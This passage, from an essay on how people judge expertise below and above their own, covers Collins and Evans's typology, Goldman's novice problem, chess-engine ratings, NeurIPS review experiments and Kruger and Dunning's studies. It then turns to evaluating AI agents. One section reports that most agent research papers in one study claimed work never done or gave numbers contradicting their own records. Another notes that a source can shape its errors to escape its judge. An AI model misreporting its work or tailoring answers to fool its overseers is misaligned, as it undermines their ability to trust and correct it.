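# Judging expertise below and above one's own level

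## Who can judge whom: the kinds of expertise used to judge experts

A teacher marking a pupil's arithmetic knows the subject better than the pupil does, so she can judge the pupil's skill from the work itself. She can see which answers are wrong and usually why. A patient choosing a surgeon knows less about surgery than the surgeon does and cannot tell good technique from poor. He has to judge the surgeon's skill by other things, such as the hospital's reputation, his family doctor's opinion, and how the surgeon answers his questions.

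In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises the patient's problem when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In practice the problem is often mild, because the patient can ask another surgeon. It gets worse when the source (the person or system under judgement) exceeds the best human experts, as an AI system might in some branch of mathematics or medicine. Every human judge is then in the patient's position, so it matters a good deal what the patient's sort of judgement rests on. To classify the possibilities, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew up a "periodic table of expertises" in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007).

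### Tacit knowledge and two kinds of expert

The table starts from tacit knowledge, which Collins and Evans describe as "knowledge that we have but cannot explain". An experienced driver follows a familiar route without thinking about how, and drives worse when forced to think about it. Collins and Evans hold that people can get such knowledge only by spending time with those who have it, not from books. Some of it is knowledge of which publications specialists take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the pioneer of gravitational wave detection, published a paper that might have won him a Nobel Prize had physicists accepted its results. Collins asked a large sample of researchers in the field about the paper and found that none of them had read it. They had stopped taking Weber's claims seriously years before, which an outsider could not have learned from the published literature.

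Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as performing surgery or building a detector. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work. Collins and Evans made this distinction central to their theory in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and later tested the fluency experimentally. Collins first noticed it among sociologists who study other people's professions, but, as Physics World reports, he also found it throughout science, in managers and peer reviewers who must decide on matters outside their training. Contributory experts have it too, according to *Defending Expertise*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Collins. The border between the two kinds is not sharp, since peer reviewers mostly talk and read but plainly contribute to a field. Collins and Evans admit that they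 have no settled answer to such cases.

### Five ways of judging an expert

Collins and Evans use the word meta-expertise for expertise that people use to judge other expertise, and they distinguish five kinds.

Ubiquitous discrimination is the social sense that anyone acquires by living in a society. People use it when they put their savings in a bank rather than hand them to a stranger in the street. It can occasionally settle a technical question, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing happened. Physicists who explain why they believe in the landing tend to mention technical details, such as the radio blackout when the capsule passed behind the Moon or the slow settling of the dust, but an organisation capable of faking the landing could have faked those too. The social evidence is much stronger, because a conspiracy of that size would have leaked, and the Soviet Union, which had every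 reason to expose a fraud, kept silent. Such clear cases are rare. Many British parents relied on the same sense after 1998 when they turned against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over a link to autism for which there was never any evidence. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, consider ubiquitous discrimination too unreliable to count as a contribution to the technical side of a public decision.

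Local discrimination is also social judgement, but it comes from living or working close to the experts being judged. People near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria, including sheep farmers, distrusted its spokesmen because they remembered earlier assurances.

Technical connoisseurship is the ability to judge the products of a skill without being able to make them. A householder or an architect can tell whether someone has tiled a bathroom properly, even if they have never laid a tile.

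Downward discrimination is what the teacher does. It does not require a teacher's mastery, however. Collins and colleagues define it as the use of a possibly limited understanding "to identify those who know still less". Their example is a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Very little science is enough to see the mistake. They give this kind of judgement a modest job, that of setting a floor under the expertise a participant in a technical debate must have. (A reader's online notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), get the definition backwards and have the judge assessing people who share or exceed his own expertise.)

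Referred expertise is expertise from one field used in another. Gary Sanders took his doctorate in high-energy physics. By 1998 he was project manager of LIGO, the gravitational wave observatory, as Cohen records in *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview*. He managed the design and construction of the Thirty Meter Telescope from 2004 until he retired at the start of 2021, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders retires from managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. Collins and colleagues concluded in their 2016 paper that such a manager brings two separate things to a new field. One is technical skill, which is useful only if the manager also becomes fluent in the new field. The other is knowledge of how scientists behave. A scientist with a favourite approach will often insist that it is simple and ready to apply and that rival ideas cannot work, and an experienced manager knows when to discount this.

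### Which way a judgement can point

Ubiquitous and local discrimination require no understanding of the subject. Collins and Evans call them transmuted because the judge uses social knowledge (who is honest, who has something to hide) to reach a verdict on a technical matter. In *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), Collins and Weinel argue that people who have no sustained contact with a specialist community cannot make technical judgements but can still judge between experts in this way. In the original table, connoisseurship, downward discrimination and referred expertise are non-transmuted because they rest on some technical understanding.

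This division matters most for judging a superior. The notes in *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* label transmuted judgement "omni-directional" and the rest "down-directional", presumably because only transmuted judgement works regardless of whether the judge knows more than the source. A clerk who discovers that a laboratory has been inventing its data has good grounds for disbelieving its director, even if he could not follow a page of the director's papers. Someone making a technical judgement compares the source's claim with her own understanding, and she has nothing to compare it with where the source understands more than she does.

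People can make social judgements about experts who know more than they do, but those judgements are not necessarily good. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for the Australian parliament, write that social expertise helps a person decide whom to believe but does not equip him to judge what to believe. An honest expert with no stake in the matter can be wrong, and the clerk would never find out. Social judgement is also harder when the source is not human. The Moon-landing argument works because everybody knows roughly how people in large organisations behave, how they gossip and what their rivals would love to expose. It is far from clear how much of that knowledge applies to an AI system.

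Scientists also use transmuted judgement, and the social knowledge it relies on, to judge their equals. When one laboratory fails to find an effect that another has reported, the second can always reply that the first did the experiment badly. If the existence of the effect is itself in dispute, no result can show who was competent, so researchers fall back on what they know of their colleagues. The gravitational wave physicists whom Collins studied considered whether they had worked with someone before, his history of failures, the size and prestige of his university and even his nationality. Collins and colleagues call this domain-specific discrimination, and they list it separately because only members of the field, or people who know it thoroughly, can do it.

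Connoisseurship fits the scheme less well. A householder who judges a tiler's work seems to be judging upward, since the tiler can tile and he cannot, yet Collins and Evans put him on the technical side, where judgement is supposed to work only downward. Their reason, as the notes quote it, is that he has "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". The rule may still hold if he is judging the wall rather than the tiler, because he may know as much as anyone about how a finished wall ought to look without knowing how to tile one. If so, "only downward" applies to the particular thing being judged, and it leaves open whether someone can judge good work by a maker far above him. Collins and colleagues have since called connoisseurship a hybrid and extended it to the users of cars and computers, whose preferences help to shape the design.

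"Above" and "below" also depend on the subject. Thomas and Buckmaster imagine an economist who takes an interest in whether wind turbines harm the health of people living nearby. He may be a contributory expert in microeconomics but have read only some journal articles on the medicine and acoustics. A reviewer in American Scientist made a related objection to the whole typology, saying that it makes sense when a single specialty is clearly the relevant one, but less sense when many specialties and go-betweens are in contention. This seems fair, because in such a dispute there may be nobody with more expertise than the other participants on the whole question, so downward discrimination can only be applied to parts of it.

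### Credentials, track record and experience

Collins and Evans consider three outward criteria that a judge who relies on social knowledge can use. Credentials are the most common, but they exclude people who learned by practice and hold no certificate. A track record of sound judgements is better evidence, but new fields have no track records and deeply disputed fields have no agreed ones, so this criterion tends to be missing where a layperson most needs it. Collins and Evans prefer experience, arguing that a person who has neither done something nor judged its products has no specialist expertise in it. They concede that experience does not guarantee competence. It separates insiders from outsiders but does little to rank the insiders.

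Credentials, track record and experience can all mislead at once. Martin Fleischmann, one of the two chemists who announced cold fusion, was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an excellent record and much relevant experience, and he kept believing in the effect after mainstream scientists had tested it and given up on it. For practical purposes, a newspaper reader who knew only that the mainstream had moved on was better placed to judge cold fusion than someone who had looked up Fleischmann's qualifications.

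Some of the criteria also apply better than others to a source that is not a person. Credentials and experience are evidence of a person's training and practice, and they count because people with similar training and practice have usually turned out to be skilled. A new kind of AI system has no such predecessors, but it can have a track record, as can anything that gives answers.

### The novice and two experts

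The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, starts from a narrower problem. A novice hears two putative experts contradict each other. A scientist in that situation could use her own views on the subject as a yardstick and see which of the two does better against it. The novice has no views of his own there, or none that he trusts. Can he be justified in believing one expert over the other while remaining a novice? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

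- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by third parties who know the field, including the credentials they have awarded
- signs of interest or bias
- the two experts' past track records

The experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because most of the statements in them are esoteric, meaning that he cannot check whether they are true. He may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give a similar impression.

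Counting heads is riskier than it looks. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to go along with X when H is true than when it is false:

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

A guru's disciple agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence, and a thousand disciples count for no more than the guru alone. The same is true of anyone who is equally likely to agree in either case, even if he agrees only 40 per cent of the time. Goldman treats ratings and credentials as another form of agreement among experts, so the same caution applies to them.

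An outsider can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This gap is a good reason to be wary of company-sponsored studies in general, though it cannot show that any particular one is wrong. A bias that a whole discipline shares is much harder for a novice to see, since the other experts he might consult would share it too.

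Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but novices often cannot get them. A juror who hears two expert witnesses cannot check how often each has been right before. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, a review of the psychology of expertise, adds that jurors lack the knowledge to analyse what they hear, that experts struggle to explain their methods, and that court procedure limits how closely anyone can examine the evidence. The review links these difficulties to wrongful convictions.

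## Judging downward: how a superior assesses an inferior

### Marking a flawed proof

An examiner asks a first-year mathematics student to prove that √6 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The student supposes that √6 = a/b, with the fraction in lowest terms, and squares both sides to get a² = 6b², so 6 divides a². The student then writes that 6 must divide a, because any number that divides a square also divides its root. Substituting a = 6c, where c is a whole number, gives b² = 6c², so by the same rule 6 divides b. This contradicts the assumption that a/b was in lowest terms, so the student concludes that √6 is irrational.

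The conclusion is true, the algebra is right, and 6 does divide a. But the student's rule is false, since 4 divides 36 but does not divide 6. The examiner can notice this in several ways. Her own proof handles the primes 2 and 3 separately, using the fact that a prime that divides a square also divides its root, and the student's proof lacks that step. She has probably seen the same false rule in other scripts. She can also try the argument on √4, where it would "prove" that 2 is irrational.

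Next she decides how much the mistake matters. If the student had written 35c² for 36c², the algebra would have broken down, but she would treat that as a slip and take off a mark. She takes off more marks for the false rule, even though it doesn't affect the conclusion, because a student who believes it will go on to prove things that are not true. To grade the script, she then needs to know what better ones look like. A better student would have handled 2 and 3 properly, and a much better one might have proved that the square root of any whole number is either whole or irrational. Someone who had only seen scripts like this one could not tell whether it was near the top of the range or in the middle.

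The examiner has her own answer, knows the usual errors and how serious each one is, and knows what better work looks like. A classmate who believes the same false rule as the student would find nothing wrong with the proof. Some downward judgements require less knowledge; for example, a little science was enough to dismiss the protester's claim about radioactive crops.

### Chess engines as examiners

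In chess, computers can do this kind of marking and put numbers on it. An engine, a program that calculates chess moves, scores a position in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). The best engines now play far better than any human, so the engine's top move can serve as the right answer. The loss on a move is the score of the engine's top move minus the score of the move that the player chose. The average loss over T moves is

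$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[e(m_0^t) - e(m_*^t)\right]$$

where e is the engine's score from the player's point of view, m₀ is the engine's top move and m\* is the move played. In a worked example in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black makes a move that costs him 0.19 pawns. Suppose that over the next four turns he finds the engine's move three times and loses 0.31 pawns once. His average loss over the five moves is 0.50/5, or 0.10 pawns.

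The raw average counts a lost pawn the same whether the position was won or level, which *Game Intelligence* (2023) describes as its main weakness. One remedy is to convert scores into chances of winning. With the formula that *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) takes from the chess site Lichess, a player who loses a pawn from a level position gives up about 9 percentage points of winning chances, while a player who was nine pawns ahead gives up about 1.5. The conversion weights errors by how much they matter, which is roughly what the examiner does when she weighs a slip against a false rule.

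In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan and his colleague Guy Haworth used engine scores to rate human players. They ran the engine Rybka 3 over tournament games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings (the standard chess rating, based on game results). They skipped the first eight turns of each game and any position where one side led by more than three pawns, and they scaled down losses in lopsided positions. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700, among the best in the world, lost an average of 0.056 pawns per move and chose the engine's top move 56 per cent of the time. Players rated about 1600 lost 0.137 pawns per move and chose it 43 per cent of the time. Between these levels, the average loss rose as the rating fell, apart from a small reversal between 1900 and 1800.

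To get from moves to ratings, Regan and Haworth fitted a model of a fallible player. A move with a scaled loss of δᵢ gets the weight

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

and the model turns the weights into probabilities by setting pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀ is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter s reflects how finely a player can tell moves apart, and c how consistently he avoids the bad ones. Take a position with only two playable moves, one of them worse by half a pawn on the scaled measure. With the fitted values, a 2700 player chooses the worse move about one time in seven and a 1600 player about one time in four.

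The same procedure works backwards. An analyst finds the s and c that best fit one player's moves, then looks up the Elo rating that usually goes with those values. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) calls the result an Intrinsic Performance Rating. Part of its appeal is a larger sample, because a professional may play only 50 games in a busy year but makes dozens of decisions in each. In a post on the forum TalkChess, Regan says his later work implies that one can estimate a rating from the player's big mistakes alone.

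According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), Regan's system is the de facto standard for detecting players who cheat with a computer, and FIDE, the international chess federation, uses it. The model predicts how often a player of a given rating should match the engine's top move, and the test measures how far he exceeds that prediction. If he has a 50% chance of matching in each of 100 positions, the expected number of matches is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Matching 70 times would put him four standard deviations above expectation, which is about where the system flags a player. Regan warns that anyone who scans enough players will find some honest ones who look guilty. An examiner makes a similar comparison when a weak student hands in a brilliant essay.

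In 2011, Regan and Haworth used an engine setting that they put at about 2650 to 2700, based on estimates from one of Rybka's designers, so it was no stronger than the best players in their sample. The average losses still came out in the right order at the top, which suggests that a judge with thousands of moves to go on does not need to be much stronger than the players it assesses. Cases where even weaker engines rank stronger players belong under upward judgement.

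### Where knowing more is not enough

A judge who has more expertise in general can have less on the point at issue. After the Chernobyl disaster, scientists had to advise the sheep farmers of Cumbria, whose pastures were radioactive. As Collins and colleagues tell it, the scientists saw a problem about the half-lives of isotopes and how they interact with soil and vegetation, so the farmers' knowledge did not seem relevant. If the scientists had framed it as a problem about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, the farmers would have counted among the experts. A physicist who dismissed a farmer's objection about the habits of sheep because the farmer knew no physics might have thought he was judging an inferior, even though the farmer knew more about the subject than he did.

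Experts can also misjudge what beginners find hard. A driver who changes gear without thinking easily forgets how much thought it takes a learner, and may mistake an ordinary error for a lack of talent. Similarly, a chess engine may score a position as level because one difficult sequence of moves holds it, even though a human player may have little chance of finding that sequence. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in the results of human games from positions that engines assess as equal. The human annotators in *Hallucinations on the Board* also routinely disagreed with the engine about moves on the border between good and bad, often for sound practical reasons. Regan's model partly avoids this problem because it uses the engine to identify the right moves but judges a player against what other players of each rating actually did.

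### Two committees, the same papers

The mechanism is much weaker when the judge is no longer clearly more expert than the source. The online notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* give peer review as their example of downward discrimination, but a reviewer is often about as expert as the author and may well know less about the paper's exact subject. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how much such reviewers agree.

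Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a larger repeat of the experiment, which the programme chairs ran in 2021. This time the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

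| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected if committees had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee would have turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by a large margin, and about half of each conference's programme depended on which committee read the paper. The 2021 rate of disagreement, 23 per cent, looks slightly lower partly because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, it is about 27 per cent. But many of the disputed papers were borderline by the reviewers' own account, and if near misses are not counted as disagreements, the 23 per cent falls to 16.

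Cortes and Lawrence also looked for the source of the disagreement by modelling each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, the shared and personal parts varied by almost the same amount (1.28 against 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

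The noise differed between the top and bottom of the scale. Seven years later Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among the rejected papers they could trace to publication elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The 2021 results suggest the same, since the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and agreed on only 3. Citations are a rough measure of merit and the choice of highlights is partly a matter of taste, so I would not rely on either result alone. But this is the pattern one would expect if weak papers are below the reviewers' own level and strong ones are at or above it.

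### Mistaking one's own level

For 24 of the 2021 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts, and each committee was unanimous. If those papers had a correct verdict, then in each case one of the committees was wrong without any member dissenting.

A single judge has even less warning. Suppose the marker of the √6 proof also believes the student's false rule. He gives the flawed script full marks, but takes a mark off a better student's script for needless complication because it deals with 2 and 3 separately. He has compared both scripts with his own answer and ranked them, as a competent examiner would, so he can't tell from the procedure that the second student knows more than he does. Anyone who wrongly believes himself superior will see a disagreement as the other person's mistake, and his confidence doesn't show whether he is judging downward or upward.

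People overrate their own position. Beygelzimer and colleagues report a survey in which NeurIPS authors gave their papers a median acceptance chance of about 70 per cent, when the conference accepted about a quarter. This is optimism about their work rather than their rank as judges, but an author who overrates his paper is badly placed to assess a reviewer who criticises it.

We therefore need evidence from outside a judgement to tell whether it is being made downward or upward. For chess engines, that evidence is their wins against people, which anyone can count. The competent examiner can show the student that 4 divides 36 but not 6, which he can check without trusting her. When two people disagree and neither has such evidence, both may sincerely believe that they are judging downward.

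### Researchers judging AI agents

In some subjects, including research, people still judge AI systems from above. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on their own. One question was about the "personas" of language models and how far one can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model have shifted away from what it was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further computing power and access to the web. They could not look up the answers, because the papers were not public. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

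The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data-shift paper a 1. In the data-shift paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the choice of experiments was bizarre and the traits were hand-picked. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow. They were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering. They also noted that the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early ideas, but the agents had dropped them after small, weak tests.

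The agents could also consult AI reviewers, so we can see what the human experts added. The AI reviews raised many of the same faults but listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents' own review program mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. So the program could find errors but was worse than the experts at weighing them and rating the paper. We don't know whether it could have recognised a good paper, because it never reviewed one.

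Experts still misjudged what the agents would find hard. Before the results came in, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. In fact, the agents got past every technical obstacle but one.

Two papers are a very small sample, but grading in this depth takes too much work to cover many more. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and co-wrote the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. They reran the data-shift question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. Newer models may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another test of scientific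 work on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 22 per cent, while the developers of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra report 53 and 65 per cent.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra, on 15 open problems. Scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to their own work and stated the conditions that a successful paper would have to meet. None of the 135 submissions met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The scientists did not have the answers, since nobody had yet done the research, but they could set a standard because they knew what an answer would have to show. GPT-6 Astra marked the submissions instead of the scientists,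 although it was also one of the agents under test.

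## Judging upward: why it fails on one answer and can work over many

In the *Charmides* (170–171), Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell whether someone else is a doctor. Critias has proposed that temperance is a "knowledge of knowledge", a general ability to tell people who know things from people who only think they do. Socrates objects that a man with only this ability could see that someone knows something, but not what he knows. To find out whether someone is a doctor, one has to question him about health and disease and check whether what he says is true and what he does is right. That requires knowing medicine, so the temperate man cannot tell a doctor from a quack unless he is also a doctor.

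The argument also applies to other subjects. A judge decides whether an answer is right by comparing it with what she knows, so she can recognise only the right answers she could have given herself. The marker who shared the student's false rule about √6 took a mark off the better script because he lacked the knowledge that made it better.

### Students grading students

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes a similar argument about everyday skills. It argues that the skills that make someone competent are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain", whether one's own or anyone else's. For example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one. People who lack a skill therefore make mistakes and also fail to notice them.

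The paper's third study tested how well people rated others as well as themselves, though most accounts concentrate on the self-ratings. Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and the student had to decide whether the underlined part was correct or choose one of four rewordings. The students then estimated their scores and how they ranked among their classmates.

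Four to six weeks later, the students from the bottom and top quarters came back. Each received five tests that other students had completed, chosen to reflect the range of scores in the class, and estimated how many questions each of the five had answered correctly.

| | Bottom quarter (17 students) | Top quarter (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Their own estimate of that score | 12.9 | 16.9 |
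| Average rank in the class (percentile) | 10th | 89th |
| Their own estimate of that rank | 61st | 70th |
| Correlation between the grades they gave and the real scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error in grading the five tests | 17.4 questions | 9.2 questions |

The weaker students were off by about three and a half questions per test and the stronger students by fewer than two. The weaker students were mostly judging upward, since most of the tests they graded came from people who had done better, while the stronger students were mostly judging downward.

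Kruger and Dunning then gave the students back their own tests and asked them to rate themselves again. The top quarter raised their estimates of their rank and their general ability. They had known roughly how many questions they got right but had assumed that their classmates did about as well, and they learned otherwise by grading five tests. The bottom quarter did not lower their estimates, even though they had just looked at several tests better than their own. Their estimates rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

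In a fourth study, Kruger and Dunning tried to improve students' ability to recognise right answers by teaching them the skill being tested. The 140 students were given ten logic puzzles about cards. Each puzzle had a rule, such as "every card showing a vowel has an odd number on its back", and students had to say which cards they would need to turn over to test it. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and believed they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave half of all the students, chosen at random, a ten-minute lesson in testing such rules, while the other half did an unrelated task for the same length of time. Afterwards, everyone went back over their earlier answers and marked each one right or wrong.

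In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who had not taken it. The trained students also lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The lesson therefore gave students the ability to recognise errors as well as avoid them. But Socrates' argument requires that there is no other way to learn to recognise errors, and the experiment did not test any other way.

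Kruger and Dunning did not claim that their argument applies to every skill. It fits grammar and logic, where being good at the subject means understanding the rules. It fits basketball less well, since many coaches understand the game thoroughly but can't play it. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. The argument is strongest when the judge has no such help and must rely on her own opinion of what the answer should be.

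### What the statistical objection touches

Dunning told Scientific American that the Dunning-Kruger effect is "actually many results". The best known is that people who do badly at something greatly overestimate how well they did. Critics regard much of this as an artefact of how the studies measured it.

Another article in Scientific American objects to the use of ranks. In one of the studies, the lowest-scoring students thought they had beaten 62 per cent of the test-takers, close to the 68 per cent that the highest-scoring students guessed. Suppose that everyone, good or bad, guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter averages 12.5 by definition, so its members overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 points, and the top quarter averages 87.5, so its members underestimate themselves by an average of 22.5. The familiar pattern appears even though the weak students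 have no special inability to judge themselves. The size of the error also depends heavily on the measure. In the grammar study, the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by 51 percentile points but their score by only 3.7 questions out of 20.

Another, related objection appeals to regression to the mean. Self-estimates match real scores only loosely, so people with extreme scores will on average give less extreme estimates, and those at the very bottom have almost no room to underestimate. Kruger and Dunning conceded that this effect was inevitable but replied that it could not be the whole explanation, because the bottom quarter misjudged themselves by nearly four times as much as the top quarter. This reply is weak, since a general habit of rating oneself above average also makes the errors at the bottom larger than those at the top, as in the example of the 65th percentile. Their second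 reply is better. The trained and untrained students in the fourth study had equally poor scores, so regression cannot explain why only the trained ones came to see how poorly they had done.

The objection therefore applies to the main comparison between how people rank themselves and where they really stand, but not to the grading of other people's tests, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of himself. However, the grading result rests on 36 students at one university, and the difference between 0.37 and 0.66 only just reached statistical significance. Students who take tests carelessly may also grade them carelessly, in which case lack of knowledge only partly explains their poor grading.

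Dunning later studied how people judge those who know more than they do. In the abstract of a talk about the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", he says that people "often fail to recognize high competence or genius" in the people and ideas around them. He has also called this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. The NeurIPS reviewers, who were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, may have had the same difficulty.

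The weaker students' grades still had some relation to the truth. The correlation was low, at 0.37, but it should have been about zero if they couldn't recognise good grammar at all.

### From one answer to many

Socrates' argument is about recognising a particular answer as right. A judge who cannot do that may still be able to tell which of two sources is right more often by counting how often each agrees with her.

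Suppose that every question has two options. The judge picks the right one with probability q and the source picks it with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the source is no more likely to go wrong on the questions that the judge gets wrong than on the others. They agree when both are right, which has probability aq. They also agree when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong option to choose, and this has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). So

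$$P(\text{agree}) = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

If q is above one half, 2q − 1 is positive and the rate of agreement rises with a. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time would agree with various sources at these rates:

| Source | How often it is right | How often the judge agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As good as the judge, with independent errors | 0.70 | 0.58 |
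| Better than the judge | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Better still | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Copies the judge's answers, errors included | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Apart from the copier, the sources come out in the right order, even though three of them are better than the judge.

She is still a very bad judge of particular answers. Out of 100 questions, she will disagree with the 0.9 source on about 34. The source is right on 27 of these and she is right on 7, so she is mistaken about four times out of five when she marks one of its answers wrong. Whenever she disagrees with the perfect source, she is mistaken. The sources still come out in the right order because her mistakes count against all of them in the same way. If a source changes a wrong answer to the right one, it has a 70 per cent chance of gaining her agreement and a 30 per cent chance of losing it, so on average it agrees with her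 more often.

She also needs many questions to tell the sources apart. The true gap between the 0.8 and 0.9 sources is 10 percentage points, but she sees a gap of only 4. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she needs about 2,250 questions for each source, while someone with a perfect answer key would need about 200. If she gives both sources the same questions, she can learn from the cases where they differ, and about 1,270 questions are enough. If she is right only 55 per cent of the time, the gap shrinks to one point and she needs about 39,000 questions for each source. If she is right exactly half the time, she cannot tell the sources apart however many questions she uses, and if she is right less often than that, she will rank them in reverse order.

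The method does not help her rank herself, because she always agrees with her own answers and so always comes first. If she assumes that she is always right, she will think the perfect source is right only 70 per cent of the time. This could explain why the weaker grammar students had some success in ranking their classmates but did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better work.

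With more than two options, a judge can know less and still rank. Suppose there are k wrong options and that errors fall evenly among them. Two wrong answers now coincide only one time in k, so the rate of agreement is

$$P(\text{agree}) = aq + \frac{(1-a)(1-q)}{k}$$

and it rises with a whenever q is greater than 1/(k + 1), the rate at which someone would be right by guessing. The grammar test had five options, so a guesser would get 20 per cent right. The weaker students got 46 per cent. If they graded by comparing each test with their own answers, a classmate who got ten more questions right would have gained about three more marks from them, and about eight from the stronger students. The real errors were surely not independent, since test-writers choose wrong answers that look tempting, but it is no surprise that both groups could rank the tests to some extent and that the stronger group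 did it better.

### When the source makes the judge's mistakes

The copier in the table gets full marks even though it is right only 70 per cent of the time. Partial copying also distorts the order. A source might copy the judge's answers on a third of the questions the judge gets wrong, and answer everything else correctly. It would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the judge would agree with it 80 per cent of the time. The judge would agree with a perfect source only 70 per cent of the time, and so would rank the inferior source first.

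For two-option questions, the general formula is

$$P(\text{agree}) = aq + (1-a)(1-q) + 2c$$

where c is the covariance between the judge being right and the source being right. It is zero if their errors are independent and positive if they tend to go wrong on the same questions. The judge in the example is therefore rewarding two things, how often a source is right and how closely its errors match hers, and she cannot separate them by looking at the total.

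Asking more questions does not fix this, because it removes only random error. A judge comparing the perfect source with the 0.9 source becomes more certain that the 0.9 source is better. The copying does not have to be deliberate. Two people who studied from the same faulty textbook will make some of the same mistakes, and so will AI models that learned from similar data. A source that has learned what its judge likes to hear is even worse, because its errors are concentrated where she will not notice them.

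### A weak chess program ranks the world champions

In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko compared champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, most of whom never played one another. They analyzed games from world championship matches with a modified version of the engine Crafty, set to look 12 plies ahead (six moves by each side). José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss per move, the measure that Regan and Haworth later used.

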